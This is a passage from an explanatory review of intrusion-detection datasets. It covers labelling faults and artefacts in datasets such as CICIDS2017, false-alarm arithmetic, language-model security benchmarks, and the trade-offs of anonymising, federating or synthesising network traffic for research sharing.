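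Because of bugs, that program duplicated some features, miscalculated others and misidentified protocols. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) found systematic errors in the labels and in how the program had assembled packets into flows, and released corrected data. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to the institute's 2018 dataset. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (Lanvin and colleagues) found further faults in the labels and the packet capture, and reported that the errors substantially changed detectors' results.

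Errors in assembling flows matter because each flow gets a label. If the program closes a flow too early, the last few packets of an attack become a separate flow. This fragment does nothing harmful, but it gets an attack label because it has the attacker's address and occurs during the attack. A detector can then learn that tiny fragments are malicious and score well on the rest of the dataset, but those fragments don't exist on a network whose software assembles flows properly. Correcting the errors reduced the dataset from 3.1 million flows in the original release to 2.1 million in the improved one, based on the same recording.

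Some errors lower scores, because a detector that catches an attack labelled benign is marked as raising a false alarm. The errors can therefore favour one detector over another for reasons unrelated to their quality. Even so, most of the conference papers that used CICIDS2017 relied on the original version. Researchers also use different parts of it. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the mix of attacks in several papers with the original and found that they differed, and that some papers left out whole classes of attack. Scores from such papers are not comparable, even though the papers nominally use the same dataset.

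Researchers still use the dataset. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) starts from the corrected release and also removes exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. This is what remains:

| Type of traffic | Unique flows | Flows in each test |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,432,904 | 40,000 |
| Floods (from one source or many) | 266,778 | 10,000 |
| Port scans | 7,695 | 2,309 |
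| Password guessing | 6,933 | 2,080 |
| Botnet | 736 | 221 |
| Web attacks | 104 | 32 |
| Infiltration | 36 | Excluded |
| Heartbleed | 11 | Excluded |

Cleaning fixes the errors but can't add attacks that the creators didn't record. Floods make up 94% of the attack flows, so a detector that recognised only floods could still catch 94% of attack flows. With only 32 web attacks in a test, detecting one more or one fewer changes the detection rate for web attacks by about three percentage points. Infiltration, in which an intruder gets inside and spreads, is the closest to the invented case in the accounts department, but there are too few examples to test it at all.

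### Faults that recur

The DARPA time-to-live values are an artefact, a side effect of how the data was made that happens to separate attacks from normal traffic. Such artefacts are common. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite D'Hooge and colleagues, who reached between 70% and 100% accuracy on popular datasets using only the destination port. The port is partly a legitimate signal, since password guessing against a remote login service has to use that service's port. But administrators use the same port every day, so a detector that flagged all traffic to it would be useless.

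Training a simple model on one feature at a time can reveal artefacts. If one feature separates attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly, the researcher should check whether the attack itself explains this. A flood involves an unusual number of packets, but no attack needs a time-to-live of 253, so that value is an artefact. Goldschmidt and Chudá recommend removing addresses, ports and timestamps from the training data or replacing them with broader categories, such as "local address". They also advise starting with simple models, which often perform nearly as well as complex ones and make it easier to see what the detector has learned.

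Labels are uncertain even when the people who recorded the data also launched the attacks. They commonly label all traffic between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during the attack as malicious. But an infected machine also produces ordinary traffic, such as requests to find other machines on its local network. Recordings of real networks often depend on other detectors for their labels. MAWILab, a long-running collection from an internet backbone, labels its traffic automatically with a combination of anomaly detectors. Goldschmidt and Chudá think those detectors are probably out of date, because the project has been inactive since 2015. If a new detector found an anomaly they missed, it would be scored as a false alarm.

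The proportion of attacks is often far from realistic. In TII-SSRC-23, a dataset from 2023, only 1,300 of 8.7 million flows are benign. UWF-ZeekData22 comes from a university course in which students attacked and defended part of a network, but 99.9999% of its malicious traffic is scanning and other reconnaissance. A detector could score almost perfectly on this dataset without being able to recognise a break-in.

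Attacks also go out of date. Hindy and colleagues, whom Goldschmidt and Chudá cite, estimated that public datasets cover only 33% of known attacks. Old attacks are a smaller problem for detectors trained only on normal traffic, which is why Mahoney and Chan still considered the 1999 attacks usable. But normal traffic also goes out of date as people adopt new applications and devices. Some attacks were never realistic. Catillo and colleagues found that many of the flooding attacks in public datasets would not have disrupted their target, or would have worked only on an unrealistically configured one.

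Another fault is how researchers divide the data. Only 23% of the datasets come with separate training and test parts, so users usually make their own, often at random. When an attack produces thousands of similar flows within a few minutes, a random split puts some in each part, and the detector is tested on near-copies of records it was trained on. *Hybrid Model For Intrusion Detection Systems*, for example, randomly selected about 88,000 records from CICIDS2017 for training and 66,000 for testing. It also described the dataset as real-world traffic, although the users were simulated.

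Goldschmidt and Chudá recommend that all the training data come from before the test data, as it would in real use. This removes the near-copies if the attacks differ between the two periods, but both parts still come from the same network. Moving a detector to another network causes a distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the data it later receives. A test on one network can't measure the effect of this shift, so Goldschmidt and Chudá advise testing on several datasets, one at a time. Merging the datasets creates a new artefact if the attacks come from one network and the benign traffic from another, because the detector can learn to tell the networks apart.

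Dataset creators could prevent many of these problems. The review recommends that they publish the raw packets along with the features, the code that extracted and labeled them, the exact time and settings of every attack, a fixed split into training and test data, and a list of known defects, which most creators leave out.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a dataset without errors can mislead if attacks are much more common in it than on a real network. Suppose a firm's network produces a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. Each day it raises 99 correct alarms and, from the 999,900 benign events, 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If an analyst needs one minute to check each alarm, a day's alarms take about 168 hours to check, which would occupy 21 people working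 eight-hour shifts.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If $\pi$ is the proportion of events that are malicious, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the proportion of attacks makes an enormous difference:

| Setting | Malicious share of events | Precision |
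|---|---|---|
| Test data from *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* | 27% | 97% |
| The firm's network | 0.01% | 1% |

For half of the firm's alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or one benign event in 10,000. Measuring a rate that low takes a lot of benign data. With 40,000 benign test flows, the researcher would expect only four false alarms, and chance could easily make the count two or seven.

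Accuracy, the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly, is even less informative. The firm's detector is 99% accurate, but a program that never raises an alarm would be 99.99% accurate. Goldschmidt and Chudá recommend reporting several measures, including precision and the false-alarm rate.

The example is somewhat harsher than real life because it treats every event separately. Many false alarms have the same cause, such as a nightly backup, and an analyst can silence them together. An intrusion also usually leaves several records, and the detector needs to catch only one of them. If an intrusion left 40 records and the detector had a 20% chance of catching each, independently of the others, it would miss all of them about once in 7,500 intrusions. A firm could then accept a lower detection rate per record in exchange for far fewer false alarms. In practice, however, the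 records of one intrusion resemble each other, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss others.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave several reasons why network operators hardly used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, although researchers had published many. Machine learning worked well in other fields, such as product recommendation, where a mistake does little harm. In intrusion detection, a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed attack may be disastrous. Normal traffic also varies so much that harmless events are often unusual. An operator who learns only that some traffic is unusual still has to work out what it means and what to do about it. Sommer and Paxson added that researchers lacked suitable data for evaluation, so they could not easily show that a detector would cope with these problems.

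Better datasets would address the last of these problems directly and let researchers measure how serious the others are. They would not make errors less harmful or alarms easier to interpret. Goldschmidt and Chudá report that only a fraction of network monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s.

### Records from working organisations

A few datasets come from networks in everyday use at work. Los Alamos National Laboratory has released two of these. The first, usually called Kent 2016 after its creator, covers 57 days of host and network records and includes staged attacks. Its records are not labelled, so users have to identify the attacks indirectly. The second, the Unified Host and Network Data Set, has nearly 18 billion flows and no labels at all. Both are useful for studying how a large organisation's network normally behaves, but Goldschmidt and Chudá consider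 the heavy anonymisation and lack of direct labels serious limitations in both.

Companies have also contributed records. UGR'16 contains more than four months of flow summaries from an internet provider, long enough to show daily and weekly cycles. It includes both real and staged attacks, and its creators labeled the real ones using existing detection methods. Appraise H2020 comes from a shopping mall's network, where researchers staged three kinds of attack. They published little detail about the network or how they carried out the attacks.

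Microsoft's GUIDE, released in 2024, is different because it is built from alerts. It covers about a million security incidents at more than 6,000 of the company's customers. Each incident has a verdict of real attack, suspicious-looking but harmless activity, or false alarm, which makes the dataset suitable for testing whether an AI system can sort alerts as an analyst would. It can't be used to measure how many attacks a detector misses, because it leaves out attacks that set off no alert. The verdicts can also be wrong if the original investigations were poor.

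### Log-based tests of language models

Large language models can read logs and reports directly, and researchers have built tests of whether they can investigate an attack. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) built *ExCyTIn-Bench* from the security logs of a controlled account they set up on Microsoft's Azure cloud, collected in 57 database tables. They used detection rules written by experts to extract evidence from the logs and link it in a graph whose nodes are items such as alerts and accounts. A language model then turned pairs of nodes into 7,542 questions, using one node as the background and the other as the answer.

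For the invented intrusion, a question might describe the alert about the administrative share and ask which account the intruder used. The model would have to query the tables, find the logon on the file server and answer "m.ortiz". This is much closer to an analyst's work than sorting single records, since finding the answer may take several steps. However, the question already includes the fact that something is wrong and where to start looking. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the model would detect an attack nobody had flagged, or how often it would treat an innocent employee as a suspect.

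*CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests models on two other tasks with multiple-choice questions. In one, the model reads a report of what malware did in a sandbox, an isolated system for running suspicious programs safely. The reports come from the security company CrowdStrike and list the processes the malware started and its network activity. In the other task, the model answers questions about published reports on attackers and their methods. Language models helped write the malware questions, and people checked them.

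A question can have several correct options, and *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) explains the two ways of scoring the answers. Exact match gives credit only for choosing all the correct options and no others. The Jaccard score divides the number of correct options chosen by the number of options that are correct, chosen or both. If A, C and D are correct and a model chooses A, C and E, it scores 0 on exact match and 2/4, or 50%, on Jaccard. A model can therefore score much higher on Jaccard than on exact match. Long logs are an obstacle for small models. The full malware questions run to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), but the small models in that paper had trained on sequences of at most 8,000, so the paper does not report their results on the malware questions.

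Neither test uses logs from a company's own working network, as this comparison shows:

| Dataset or test | Source of the records | Real company network? |
|---|---|---|
| Kent 2016; Unified Host and Network | Los Alamos National Laboratory | No, but a real working network |
| UGR'16 | Internet provider | Yes |
| Appraise H2020 | Shopping mall, with staged attacks | Yes |
| GUIDE | Alerts from Microsoft's customers | Yes, but only what set off an alert |
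| ExCyTIn-Bench | Controlled Azure account | No |
| CyberSOCEval | Malware run in a sandbox, and published reports | No |

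## Ways to share security data without exposing the network

Few public datasets come from companies' own networks. A company that wants to share its data can disguise its records before publishing them, publish only measurements taken from them, let researchers analyse them without taking copies, or publish artificial traffic instead. All of these methods hide sensitive information, but most also remove something a tester might need.

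### Scrambling addresses

The simplest way to anonymise a network trace is to replace each internet address with a random one, using the same replacement every time that address appears. This hides the machines' identities, but it also hides which machines share a subnet, so an analyst can't see an intruder cross from one subnet to another. *Prefix-Preserving IP Address Anonymization* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2002) describes a method called Crypto-PAn that keeps the subnet information.

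An address such as 10.0.1.23 stands for 32 bits (ones and zeros), and machines on the same subnet have the same first bits, or prefix. Two addresses share a $k$-bit prefix if their first $k$ bits match and the next bit differs. A scrambling method is prefix-preserving if any two addresses that share a $k$-bit prefix still share a $k$-bit prefix afterwards. Xu and colleagues proved that every such method follows the same rule:

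$$y_i = x_i \oplus f(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th bit of the real address and $y_i$ is the same bit after scrambling. The symbol $\oplus$ means the bit flips if $f$ is 1 and stays the same if $f$ is 0. Whether a bit flips depends only on the bits before it. Crypto-PAn calculates $f$ by encrypting those earlier bits with a secret key and taking the last bit of the result.

Suppose the firm in the invented intrusion scrambles the address of the compromised workstation, 10.0.1.23, and that of another workstation on the same subnet, 10.0.1.40. Their first 24 bits are identical, so both addresses might now begin with 187.66.204. The last eight bits could change like this:

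| Real address | Last 8 bits | Flips (1 = flip) | Result | Scrambled address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0.1.23 | 00010111 | 10100110 | 10110001 | 187.66.204.177 |
| 10.0.1.40 | 00101000 | 10111001 | 10010001 | 187.66.204.145 |

The two addresses first differ in the third of these bits, so their first three flips are the same and later flips may differ. The trace still shows that a workstation contacted a machine on another subnet at 02:14, and the ports, times and volumes are unchanged. Two organisations that use the same key also produce the same pseudonym for the same address, so researchers can combine their traces.

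The weakness is that an attacker who recovers one real address also learns about others. If an attacker finds out that 187.66.204.177 is really 10.0.1.23, then 187.66.204.176, which differs only in its last bit, must be 10.0.1.22. The second workstation's pseudonym shares its first 26 bits with the first workstation's and differs in the 27th, so the attacker learns 27 bits of its real address, which leaves 32 possibilities.

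An attacker can first match pseudonyms to real addresses by planting traffic. In an example from *Preserving Both Privacy and Utility in Network Trace Anonymization* (Mohammady, Louafi and colleagues, 2018), the attacker sends a few connections through the network while the owner is recording. The attacker later finds them in the published trace by their times and port numbers, which the owner left unchanged, and so learns the pseudonyms of known addresses.

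### Recovering servers and network layouts

An attacker who plants traffic must know in advance that the owner will publish a trace. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Coull, Wright and colleagues (2007) identified servers without planting traffic, using only anonymised traces and public information.

They first picked out the busiest addresses and described how each one behaved. A web server, for example, sends most of its traffic from port 80. To measure how evenly a server's connections were spread over its clients, they used normalised entropy:

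$$H = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \log p_j}{\log n},$$

where $p_j$ is the share of connections that involve client $j$ and $n$ is the number of clients. $H$ is 1 if all clients connect equally often and close to 0 if one client makes nearly all the connections. A popular public website should score close to 1.

They then looked for public information that matched. In a one-day trace from a department at Johns Hopkins University, four web servers had a score of at least 0.85. The first pages of a search engine's results mentioned three of the department's web servers 30, 11 and 9 times. Coull and colleagues matched the most-mentioned names to the highest-scoring addresses, and all three matches were correct when checked against the original trace. They identified three of the department's seven significant web servers and two of its three mail servers.

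Coull and colleagues also studied traces published by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They used public records to estimate the size of the subnet that housed a particular group of servers, and ten of the 29 subnets in the traces matched that estimate. Six subnets had at least three busy web servers, and two had a machine that offered mail, web pages and file transfers. Only one subnet met all three conditions. The researchers had no original trace to check this against, so the identification is an informed guess. Across all the networks they studied, they identified 29% to 50% of the significant web servers and 66% to 100% of the mail servers.

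The Berkeley packets also contained hardware addresses, which identify network cards. If one hardware address appears with several internet addresses within a few seconds, it probably belongs to a router. Coull and colleagues grouped the scrambled internet addresses into subnets, found the routers and worked out which of them were connected. They recovered 31 subnets and got the size of only one wrong, although the laboratory had tried to hide the routers by removing the routers' own traffic.

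A firm can prevent this kind of mapping by publishing flow summaries, which usually leave out hardware addresses. But flow summaries still reveal how servers behave, and Coull and colleagues identified servers in them too. Changing the port numbers or removing the most distinctive servers would make identification harder but the trace less realistic. The attack worked on servers that the public can look up by name, and Coull and colleagues left open how exposed ordinary workstations are. A year later, in *Taming the Devil*, Coull, Wright and colleagues (2008) observed that there were few, if any, ways to measure how much privacy anonymisation provides.

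*The Risk-Utility Tradeoff for IP Address Truncation* (2009) argues that attackers can fingerprint machines under any method that keeps their addresses distinct. It recommends deleting the last bits of each address instead. Deleting eight bits would turn both workstations' addresses in the example into 10.0.1.0, so an analyst could no longer tell which one the intruder had used. In *On the Utility of Anonymized Flow Traces for Anomaly Detection*, Burkhart, Brauckhoff and May (2008) tried several techniques on three weeks of backbone network traffic and found that all except prefix-preserving scrambling made the data less useful for finding anomalies. *Methods for IP Address Encryption and Obfuscation* (Denis, 2025), a proposed internet specification, also criticises truncation for permanently destroying data and protecting privacy inconsistently. The proposal includes a new prefix-preserving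 method.

Mohammady and colleagues suggest giving the analyst many versions of a trace, only one of which has consistently scrambled addresses. The analyst runs the same analysis on every version, and the owner privately retrieves the result from the consistently scrambled one. In tests on an internet provider's traffic, the method leaked less than 1% of the information that Crypto-PAn leaked and was comparably useful. It suits a firm that hires someone to analyse its traffic, but it is less suitable for a public dataset because researchers would not know which of their results were valid.

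### The University of Virginia's campus records

Anonymising a working network's logs requires handling much more than addresses. *Challenges with collecting, anonymizing, sharing and using high-speed network-traffic data*, by Nottingham, Collyer and colleagues, describes how a University of Virginia team did this for a DARPA project on detecting attacks. Monitoring equipment at the edge of the campus network turned 12 to 14 gigabits of traffic per second into about a terabyte of logs each weekday. A computer inside the security team's network removed personal information before the researchers received any data.

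The team used a version of Crypto-PAn to anonymize IP addresses. Web addresses were harder to anonymize because they can contain usernames, passwords and credit card numbers. The team wrote software that disguised these parts but kept server and parameter names, which help reveal attacks. Processing one day's logs took 50 to 90 minutes on a 48-core machine.

The university's lawyers and head of information security approved sharing the data with outsiders only if nobody could download it. The team therefore gave outside researchers accounts on the university's computers so they could "bring their code to the data." About 46 people from 18 organisations had accounts.

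The data was still hard to label because public lists of malicious and harmless addresses were unreliable and commercial threat intelligence was expensive. The team also recreated the traffic of known malware, such as WannaCry, and merged it into the campus logs for training, although a detector can then learn to tell the two sources apart instead of recognizing malware. The resulting models found some compromised machines but raised too many false alarms. Logs from the edge of the network also don't show lateral movement, so researchers asked for more sensors inside the network.

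### Publishing measurements instead of originals

A firm can also keep its original data and publish only features extracted from it. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) did this for 1.1 million Windows programs, to help researchers train and test malware detectors. Sharing the programs themselves would have been harder. Copyright often prevents people from sharing harmless programs, and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, forbids its customers to pass files on. People might also have handled the malicious programs carelessly.

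For each program, Anderson and Roth published a hash, the month in which it first appeared, a label if it had one, and eight groups of features. The features include the program's size, the Windows functions it uses and how often each byte value occurs. To protect privacy, they published statistics about the text inside a program, such as the number of web addresses, instead of the text itself. A simple classifier trained on the features caught more than 98% of the malicious test files while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. Anderson and Roth acknowledge that the task was relatively easy, because they labeled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products agreed.

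Publishing features instead of files limits what others can test. Anderson and Roth compared their classifier with MalConv, a neural network that reads the whole file. With false alarms below 0.1%, MalConv caught 92.2% of the malware and their classifier caught 93%. They had the files, but anyone repeating the comparison must first use the hashes to obtain them elsewhere. Errors are also harder to correct without the original data. Researchers repaired the flow summaries in CICIDS2017, for example, by going back to the recorded packets.

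Despite these limits, the dataset has been very useful. More than 600 papers had cited it by the time Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) published a successor, *EMBER2024*, covering 3.2 million files. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) still used programs from the original, all scanned before 2018. EMBER2024 doesn't include the programs either, but people with VirusTotal access can download them using code that Joyce and colleagues provide. It also adds features, such as details of a program's digital signature, that nobody could have calculated from the original release.

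EMBER shows that sharing features instead of the original files can avoid copyright and safety problems. Sharing features may not hide a firm's network, however, because a flow summary is already a set of measurements and can still identify a server.

### Bringing researchers to the data

A firm doesn't have to disguise its records as heavily if they never leave its premises. The security company Symantec tried this with its Worldwide Intelligence Network Environment, or WINE. Shou writes in *Ethical Considerations of Sharing Data for Cybersecurity Research* that WINE offered academics telemetry from more than 75 million machines, along with 5.5 million malware samples. Researchers chose datasets from a catalogue and submitted a proposal for review by a board of Symantec staff and outsiders. Approved researchers worked on Symantec's premises. They owned any resulting inventions, and the company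 encouraged them to publish.

Symantec planned to archive the datasets indefinitely, as far as cost and law allowed, so later researchers could repeat an experiment on the same data. Shou contrasts this with PREDICT, a US government archive that relied on outside providers, who could withdraw their datasets. But WINE's archive also depended on Symantec's willingness to keep it. Shou, who worked at Symantec, admits that restricting access conflicts with scientific openness, since a reviewer the company turns away can't check the results.

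This method preserves the most detail, but the host has to pay for it. The Virginia team needed staff to run the computers and support outside users, and it didn't know how to fund this after its four-year grant ended. The host also has to check what researchers take away, because a table of results or a detector trained on the records can contain sensitive information. Coull and colleagues warn that violations of such access rules can be hard to detect.

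Federated training lets several firms train one detector without pooling their records. A coordinator sends each firm the same model. Each firm trains it on its own records and returns only the changed parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The coordinator combines them, usually giving more weight to firms with more records, and sends out the new version for another round. If $w_k$ is the value of a parameter at firm $k$, which has $n_k$ of the $n$ records, the new value is

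$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k.$$

For example, if a firm with one million records returns 0.2 for some parameter and a firm with three million returns 0.6, the combined value is 0.5.

The raw records stay where they are, but the parameters can reveal something about them. Because nobody can inspect all the data, mistakes in one firm's labels are hard to find. A similar arrangement would work for testing. Suppose two firms each have 50 labeled attacks and run the same detector on their own networks. If one reports 40 detections and the other 10, outsiders learn that the detector performs very differently on the two networks without seeing any flows, though they still have to trust the firms' labels.

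### Adding noise to statistics

A firm can answer questions about its records without showing them to anyone. Exact answers can be revealing, however. If 12 workstations contacted a malicious server and someone already knows about 11 of them, the total gives away whether the last one did too. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise. A method $M$ of producing answers is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's or machine's data, and for any set $S$ of possible answers,

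$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

Including or excluding one machine can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy.

For a count of machines, the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and has density $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}e^{-\varepsilon|x|}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the firm might publish 13 instead of 12, and the noise is within 3 of zero about 95% of the time. Suppose an outsider knows about the other 11 workstations and thinks there is a 50% chance that the last one contacted the server. The published number can raise that estimate to at most 73%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it can raise the estimate to only 52.5%, but the noise is often as large as 10 or 20. Noise of that size would make a count of 12 useless but hardly affect a count of 12,000.

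The guarantee holds whatever else the outsider knows, which none of the address-scrambling methods can offer. It weakens with repeated use because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so ten answers with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each have a total $\varepsilon$ of 1. It also depends on what the firm chooses to protect. One workstation can produce thousands of flows, so noise that hides a single flow doesn't hide the workstation. Hiding any one machine doesn't hide facts that show up in the records of many machines, such as the existence of a busy file server.

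Statistics can help someone design realistic traffic, but they can't replace a trace, because a detector has to examine individual flows. Mohammady and colleagues point out that the noise and aggregation in these statistics rule out any analysis that needs accurate or detailed records.

### Traffic from generative models

Generative models learn the patterns in a real trace and produce new traffic that resembles it. None of the conversations in the new traffic took place. In *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic*, Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked four generators trained on five datasets to test whether this makes the output safe to publish.

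One attack was designed to detect whether a recording had been part of the training data. It correctly identified between 0% and 88% of training recordings, depending on the model and dataset, while wrongly identifying at most 1% of other recordings. These figures may overstate the danger to any single recording, because all the recordings left out of training for comparison contained types of traffic that the models had never seen. The attack may partly have detected those unfamiliar types.

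The evidence of copying is more direct. One generator, NetSSM, reproduced more than 35% of the real source addresses in some datasets. When Tran and colleagues mapped the 100 heaviest connections between hardware addresses, NetSSM's output in some cases contained every machine and link in the original. The addresses that appeared most often in the training data were the most likely to leak, and these tend to belong to the most important servers. More rounds of training made leaks worse. For NetSSM in particular, letting the attacker see the model's parameters also made them worse, which is a concern for federated training too.

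Replacing the addresses with random pseudonyms before training stopped NetSSM from copying stretches of the original packets verbatim. When Tran and colleagues trained a second program on NetSSM's output to recognise devices or services, that program's accuracy fell by about five percentage points. But pseudonyms preserve the pattern of connections, so an attacker might still recognise servers by their behaviour. Adding differentially private noise to selected packet fields reduced accuracy by at most two points and made those fields harder to exploit, but it did little to prevent copying. Tran and colleagues conclude that a firm should treat synthetic traces as sensitive data.

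### Traffic from scripts

Traffic from scripted users and attacks avoids this problem because it needn't contain anyone's records. The designers also know which flows belong to the attack. In *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) at the defence company Thales tested how well a detector trained on such traffic coped when the traffic changed. They emulated a company network with five ordinary users and two machines that an attacker already controlled. Scripts browsed websites and used a file server at partly random times. The attacker exploited a flaw in an internal web server, collected sensitive files, copied them back to a machine it already controlled, sent them out of the network and deleted the evidence.

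Hürten and colleagues ran variations of this scenario to create four datasets. They summarised each flow with 26 features and trained a neural network to sort flows into benign traffic and four stages of the attack. They measured its performance with the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ (the share of a class's flows that the detector recognises) and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

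| Dataset | What was different | UDP traffic | Malicious flows | F1 when trained on the same dataset | F1 when trained on *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Three hours, with frequent attacks | 20% | 9.2% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| *b* | More realistic delays between actions | 18% | 1.5% | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.82 |
| *c* | Five hours | 20% | 9.3% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| *d* | Flood of harmless name queries | 90% | 1.1% | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.27 |

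Computers use UDP, a transport protocol, to look up the addresses for website names, among other things. In dataset *d*, browsers kept trying to send usage data to an outside service whose name they couldn't look up. The failed queries made up about 216,000 of the 238,000 flows.

On dataset *a*, the detector recognised practically all the benign flows and nearly all those where the attacker copied files back or sent them out. It made most of its mistakes in telling file collection apart from evidence deletion, which both involve short commands. The detector trained on *a* also did well on *b* and *c*, but its score fell by 69% on *d*. The rarity of attacks alone can't explain this drop, because attacks were almost as rare in *b*. The attacks in *d* could be recognised, since a detector trained on *d* scored at least 0.74 there.

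The F1 score doesn't show how much of the collapse came from missed attacks and how much from false alarms. If the detector had flagged just 5% of the failed queries, it would have raised about 10,800 false alarms, roughly four times the 2,700 or so malicious flows in dataset *d*.

A rise in UDP traffic from 20% to 90% is large, though Hürten and colleagues describe the changes that caused the failure as minor. But the cause was an ordinary fault in which one background service couldn't find its server. Real networks have many such faults, and someone writing scripts is unlikely to think of them all. All four datasets also came from the same emulated network with the same attack, so the good results on *b* and *c* are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on other networks. Hürten and colleagues have not yet tested it on real traffic.

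The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Privacy | Realism | Cost | Can others replicate results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-preserving scrambling | Weak: attackers can identify some servers and then their neighbours | High | Low for addresses, much higher for full logs | Yes, on the same trace |
| Truncated addresses | Better, but uneven | Lower: single machines disappear | Low | Yes, on the same trace |
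| Published features | Depends on the features | Real, but limited to what the publisher measured | Moderate | Yes, for detectors that use those features |
| Controlled access | Good if researchers follow the rules | Highest | High: staff, computers and reviews | Only approved researchers, while the host keeps the data |
| Federated training | Records stay put, but parameters can leak | High | High: every firm must prepare and label data | Only with the same firms' cooperation |
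| Differentially private statistics | Provable for one person or machine, not for the network's layout | Good for large counts, but no individual records | Low | Others can reuse the figures but not check them |
| Generative models | From good to very poor, depending on the model | Varies with the model and its training data | Moderate, plus privacy tests | Yes, if the firm publishes the output |
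| Scripted users and attacks | Very good, unless the scripts copy a real network | Limited by what the designers know | Moderate | Yes, if the designers publish the data or scripts |

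## The case for public or shared datasets

The argument for sharing security data has six steps:

1. Progress in defending networks depends on results that other people can check.
2. Checking a result requires the data behind it.
3. Today's public data is inadequate.
4. Safeguards can make the harm from releasing better data small enough to accept.
5. Firms will not supply the data unaided.
6. Governments or consortia should therefore pay for shared data or require it.

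The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that researchers would use the data enough to justify the cost.

### Checking results on the same data

A security company can improve its detector without publishing anything. It can test new versions on its customers' networks, and customers can leave if the detector misses too many attacks. But this secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out which product is best or whether a published result is right.

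Researchers sometimes negotiate one-time access to a company's records. According to claffy, Clark and colleagues (2021) in *Workshop on Overcoming Measurement Barriers to Internet Research (WOMBIR 2021) Final Report*, the resulting paper may report important findings, but a company employee is often among its authors, and other researchers usually can't get the data to repeat the analysis. The DARPA evaluations had serious faults, but Mahoney and Chan could demonstrate them because the recordings were public.

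Someone could instead check a detector by running it on a different network, which is a better test of whether it works elsewhere. If it scores lower there, however, the tester needs the original data to tell whether the original result was wrong or the two networks simply differ. This supports shared access to the data but not necessarily a public download, since the owner can let researchers run their programs on its computers, as the University of Virginia did.

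Researchers could make better use of the many datasets they already have, but that wouldn't supply the records that are missing. Chizari et al. (2026), in *A Tri-Axis Systematic Literature Review of AI-Powered Cyber Defense*, found that research still relies heavily on a few public benchmarks, and that coverage of what attackers do after breaking in is limited. The few datasets from companies contain staged attacks, use labels from other detectors, or include only alerts.

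### Keeping the harm small

Attackers can also use public data to learn about the network it came from, and to train their own copy of a detector and adjust an attack until the copy stops raising alarms. Such an attack works best against a firm that trained its detector on the same data. A firm that trains on its own traffic, and uses public data only to compare products, reveals much less to attackers. Even without a dataset, attackers can test their attacks on free detectors such as Suricata.

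The usual safeguard is to vet the users. The longest American experiment with vetting was the Department of Homeland Security's PREDICT archive. It began in 2006 and was renamed IMPACT at the end of 2015, according to *The IMPACT Project* by CAIDA, an internet research centre at the University of California, San Diego, that supplied some of the data. The programme offered a single catalogue and standard legal agreements, while the organisations that owned the data kept control of it.

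Under the rules in IMPACT's *Account Requests*, researchers needed an organisation to vouch for them and had to work in the United States or one of seven other countries, including the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. For the least sensitive data, they only had to accept the terms online. The owner had to approve each request for more sensitive data, and the most sensitive also required a signed agreement. Access normally lasted 12 months, after which researchers had to delete the data and certify that they had.

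Vetting reduces the risk but may also put off legitimate users. The invented firm described earlier could spend $200,000 preparing a trace worth $50,000 to itself and $10,000 to each of 100 research groups. Open release would produce a net gain of $850,000, before subtracting any expected loss from an attack or lawsuit. If vetting halved the number of groups, the gain would fall to $350,000, so vetting would be worthwhile only if it reduced the expected loss by more than $500,000. For a possible loss of $20 million, vetting would have to cut the probability by more than 2.5 percentage points, which is possible if the initial risk is 4% but not if it is 1%.

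Light vetting may deter far fewer people than that. *Valuing Cybersecurity Research Datasets* (Moore, Kenneally and colleagues, 2019) analysed requests for 196 IMPACT datasets from 2016 onwards. Datasets that needed the owner's approval received at least as many requests as unrestricted ones, perhaps because the most attractive data tends to be restricted. Those that needed a signed agreement had about five fewer approved requests each, after controlling for data type and other differences.

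Moore and colleagues also report that owners accepted the standard agreements and that researchers seldom objected to the terms, so legal barriers can be overcome for some data. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this is little evidence about the records that owners considered too risky to offer. Those include most of what firms record inside their networks.

### Sharing without outside help

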